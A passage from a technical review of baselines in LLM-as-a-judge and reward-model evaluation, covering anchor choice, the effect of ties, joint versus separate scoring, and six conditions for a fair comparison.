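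These results matter for baselines because changing the judge changed the order of so many systems. If a study compares pointwise scores from one judge with pairwise verdicts from another, most of the difference could come from the judges.

### Comparing every model with one anchor

Many benchmarks compare each model's responses with those of a single anchor model, which avoids comparing every pair of models. A model's win rate against the anchor is its score.

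This method has much in common with pointwise scoring. It takes one call per response (two if the judge sees both orders), and adding a new model doesn't require judging the old ones again. Like *SCAN*'s method, which uses a fixed baseline answer, it passes the independence test even though the judge sees a second response. The practical difference from pointwise scoring is that the judge has a concrete reference point but may show position bias.

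The choice of reference point, or anchor, matters a great deal. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) ranked 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, using each model in turn as the anchor. They also had five judges compare every pair of models on every prompt, which took 173,250 comparisons per judge. They measured how well two rankings match with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

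The table shows some of the results with DeepSeek-V3 as judge. The human ranking comes from Chatbot Arena.

| Anchor | τ with the all-pairs ranking | τ with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 0.486 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 |
| Average of all 22 | 0.901 | 0.480 |

Models from the middle of the ranking made the best anchors, and those at either end made the worst. With Gemma as the anchor, 5 of the 231 pairs of models were in a different order from the all-pairs ranking. With o3, the strongest model, 21 were. (For the match with the human ranking, another table in the paper gives a narrower range for the same judge, from 0.371 to 0.562.)

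A very strong anchor wastes prompts. On about 500 of the benchmark's 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so the verdicts didn't show which of the others was better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if their verdicts against the anchor differ. This was the case 45% of the time with o3 and 61% with o3 Mini, the best anchor on this measure. They calculate that it takes 617 informative prompts to detect a model that does better on 55% of them. That requires about 1,010 prompts in total with o3 Mini and 1,370 with o3, both more than the benchmark has.

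An uninformative prompt is one on which the models tie. Even with the best anchor, models tied 39% of the time, although the verdicts had five levels, from a clear loss to a clear win. This rate is within the range that Girrbach and colleagues found for written scores from 1 to 10. The two studies used different data, but their figures give no reason to assume that an anchor separates responses better than a ten-point scale.

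Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of anchor matters about as much as the choice of judge. Across judges, τ between the all-pairs ranking and the human one ranged from 0.333 to 0.514, a gap of 0.181. Across anchors, the gap was between 0.181 and 0.305, depending on the judge. This comparison exaggerates the effect of anchors, because the gap between best and worst tends to be wider among 22 anchors than among five judges. The standard deviation is a fairer measure, and it still shows that both choices matter. It was 0.057 across anchors with DeepSeek-V3 as judge, and about 0.07 across judges, calculated from the published figures.

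The all-pairs ranking from DeepSeek-V3 had a τ of 0.495 with the human ranking, barely above the average anchor's 0.480, even though comparing every pair took more than ten times as many calls. Part of the remaining disagreement may come from the prompts, since Arena-Hard's are harder than most of those on Chatbot Arena.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend choosing a mid-ranked anchor and using about ten prompts to check that it is informative. But the middle of the ranking shifts as stronger models arrive, and changing the anchor means judging every model again. Average scores similarly become less informative once most answers get a 9. The researchers repeat the 2023 concerns about pointwise scoring but didn't test it, so it remains open whether a good anchor beats averaging separate scores.

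### Detailed criteria against a bare prompt

*SCAN* uses pointwise scoring with MT-Bench's original 1–10 prompt as its baseline. Its new method uses criteria drawn from other models' answers and a fixed baseline answer. The judge scores each criterion from 1 to 3 and combines the scores, using weights that add up to 100, into a total between 100 and 300.

Wang and colleagues tested both methods on 636 pairs of responses with human preferences. The higher-scoring response counted as the judge's choice.

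| Judge | MT-Bench prompt (%) | New method (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.9 | 69.6 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.8 | 65.4 | 13.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59.6 | 74.5 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 10.9 |

The gains are large, but ties could account for all of them. Good answers often get the same 8 on a ten-point scale, while two responses will rarely have the same weighted total over many criteria. The description of the test includes no rule for equal scores. If ties counted as errors, awarding half a point for each would close the gap if the tie rate were 25% for DeepSeek-R1, 27% for Qwen3, 30% for Claude and 22% for GPT-4.1. All four rates are ordinary for written scores. The baseline's accuracy of 52% with a model as capable as Qwen3-32B also suggests that it was losing points to ties.

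In one intermediate version, DeepSeek-R1 wrote criteria from the question alone, without seeing any answers, and accuracy rose from 56.9% to 61.3%. That is more than half of the gain from criteria drawn from three different models' answers (64.7%), so much of the benefit of criteria didn't depend on comparing answers. When all three answers came from the same model, accuracy was only 59.7%, lower than with criteria written without any answers.

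The reported gain of 12.7 points is also somewhat high, because it uses the best order for showing the judge the three models' answers. The researchers tried all six orders, and accuracy ranged from 66.1% to 69.6%. The average was 67.7%, which would make the gain 10.8 points. With 636 pairs, the standard error of an accuracy is about 1.8 points, so the differences between orders may be noise.

The new method also raised accuracy on two existing benchmarks, from 40.7% to 59.7% on RMB but only from 55.5% to 58.7% on RewardBench 2. In both, the judge must pick the best of several responses, so the baseline can lose points there too when responses tie for first place.

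### Joint scoring against separate scoring

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, built a reward model for responses to questions about images and videos. Their baseline is a conventional Bradley-Terry reward model. The new model reads the question followed by all the responses and takes a score from the last token of each one. Training raises the score of the best response relative to the rest:

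L = −log(e^r_best / Σᵢ e^rᵢ)

With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. The network reads from left to right, so each response's score can depend on earlier responses but not later ones.

In the main comparison, both kinds of reward model were trained from two small models, Molmo2-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B, on what the paper describes as the same 73,000 examples. The table shows accuracy in percent. The reward model has to pick the best of four responses in the two MR²Bench tests and the better of two in the others.

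| Benchmark | Molmo2, separate | Molmo2, joint | Qwen3-VL, separate | Qwen3-VL, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 57.7 | 62.1 | 67.4 | 63.6 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 61.9 | 73.8 | 73.5 | 71.2 |
| MM-RLHF RewardBench | 64.7 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 84.7 |
| VideoRewardBench | 60.8 | 64.3 | 58.1 | 64.9 |
| MR²Bench-Image | 41.2 | 52.5 | 49.6 | 58.8 |
| MR²Bench-Video | 37.6 | 47.1 | 40.6 | 47.5 |
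| Average | 54.0 | 64.8 | 63.0 | 65.1 |

Joint scoring gained an average of 10.8 points over separate scoring with Molmo2 and 2.1 with Qwen3-VL. The larger gain is probably partly due to a weak baseline. Molmo2 averaged 59.7% when prompted to compare responses, without any reward training. The separate scorer did worse, even though it started from the same model and was trained on 73,000 examples. It also scored 24 points below the Qwen3-VL version on MM-RLHF RewardBench. This looks more like training that went badly than a limit of separate scoring. Ahrabian and colleagues saw similar failures in small Bradley-Terry models.

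The smaller gain was with Qwen3-VL, where separate scoring won on three of the six benchmarks. On five of the six, the joint model's results are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for a Qwen3-VL model trained on the full 436,000 examples. If the table used that model by mistake, the joint scorer had about six times as much training data as the separate scorer.

With four responses to a video question, joint scoring was up to 3.9 times faster than separate scoring because it processed the video once instead of four times. On images the saving was about half. But separate scoring can also process the video just once. The video and the question come first in the input, so the system can store the network's intermediate results for them and reuse these for every response. That would recover much of the saving and keep the scores independent.

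Yang and colleagues then used both reward models to train Molmo2 with GRPO. Molmo2's win rate on WildVision, a test of open-ended answers about images, rose from 54.6% to 60.2% with joint scores and to 55.8% with separate ones. Two of the four training runs with separate scores went wrong, including one in which the model came to answer every question with exclamation marks.

The paper attributes the difference to the "comparative" signal from joint scoring. But GRPO already turns separate scores into relative ones, so the joint scorer's higher accuracy seems at least as likely an explanation. The training settings also differed. The run with joint scores updated all the weights of the language model, while the reported run with separate scores used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. None of the four runs with separate scores matched the run with joint scores in both learning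 rate and the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

### What a fair baseline needs

The problems in these studies point to six conditions.

1. **Use the same judge and the same criteria.** Otherwise the result mixes the effect of the format with the effect of a better judge or a better prompt. For trained judges, this includes the training data. Sharing a judge isn't always enough, because training can suit it to one format. In Yang and colleagues' tests on MR²Bench-Image, R1-Reward, a judge trained to compare pairs, found the best of four responses 58.8% of the time by comparing pairs, but only 40.0% when it saw all four at once. GPT-5 did equally well both ways.
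2. **Allow an equal number of calls or tokens.** If the new method uses several calls per response, the baseline should be able to average several scores.
3. **Give the baseline the best available read-out.** For many prompted judges, this is the expected value. The best format can also depend on the judge. Wang, Zhang and Choi recommend different formats for different judges, with comparison for large models such as GPT-4o and pointwise scoring for small ones such as Llama 3.1 8B. A result from one judge may therefore not carry over to another.
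4. **State how ties count.** Reporting the tie rate as well lets readers recalculate the result under another rule.
5. **Show the responses in both orders when comparing.** In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on only 65% of pairs of similar answers after they swapped the order. They later counted a win only if it held in both orders.
6. **Choose a measure that fits the intended use.** *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) converts scores, comparisons and rankings into preferences between pairs of responses, calculates accuracy for each prompt and then averages over prompts. This puts all three formats on the same measure and suits selection among responses. A leaderboard needs a test of whether the averages put the models in the right order.

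The table checks both papers against the list.

| Condition | *SCAN* | *You Only Judge Once* |
|---|---|---|
| Same judge and criteria | same judge; the criteria are what the method changes | same starting models; training data in doubt for Qwen3-VL |
| Equal budget | no, the new method uses more calls | no, the baseline uses more computation |
| Best read-out | no, one written score from 1 to 10 | yes, a continuous score |
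| Rule for ties | not stated | hardly needed, since continuous scores rarely tie |
| Both orders | not needed, since no rival is in view | shuffled in training; no test of order reported |
| Measure fits the use | partly | yes for selection; unequal settings in the training test |

For a single pair of responses, *SCAN*'s method makes four judge calls: one to write the criteria, one to evaluate the baseline answer and one for each response. The MT-Bench prompt needs two, one for each response. On a leaderboard of 21 models, the totals are nearly equal, at 23 and 21 calls per prompt, because *SCAN*'s method needs the first two calls only once for all the models. A fairer baseline for the test on pairs would score each response twice and average the results, which would also break some ties.

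*SCAN* measures its judge's accuracy on pairs of responses but uses the judge mainly to produce a leaderboard, so the measure only partly fits that use. The judge draws its criteria from answers by GPT-4o, Doubao 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, which are also on the leaderboard. If the criteria favour the kind of answer these models write, their average scores will be too high, and accuracy on pairs might not reveal this.

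*You Only Judge Once* does not train a scorer that reads each response alone with the new loss, which is the most useful missing test. Such a scorer could still learn from groups of four or more, because the loss needs only one score per response. Comparing it with the joint scorer on the same data would show how much the gain depends on seeing the other responses.
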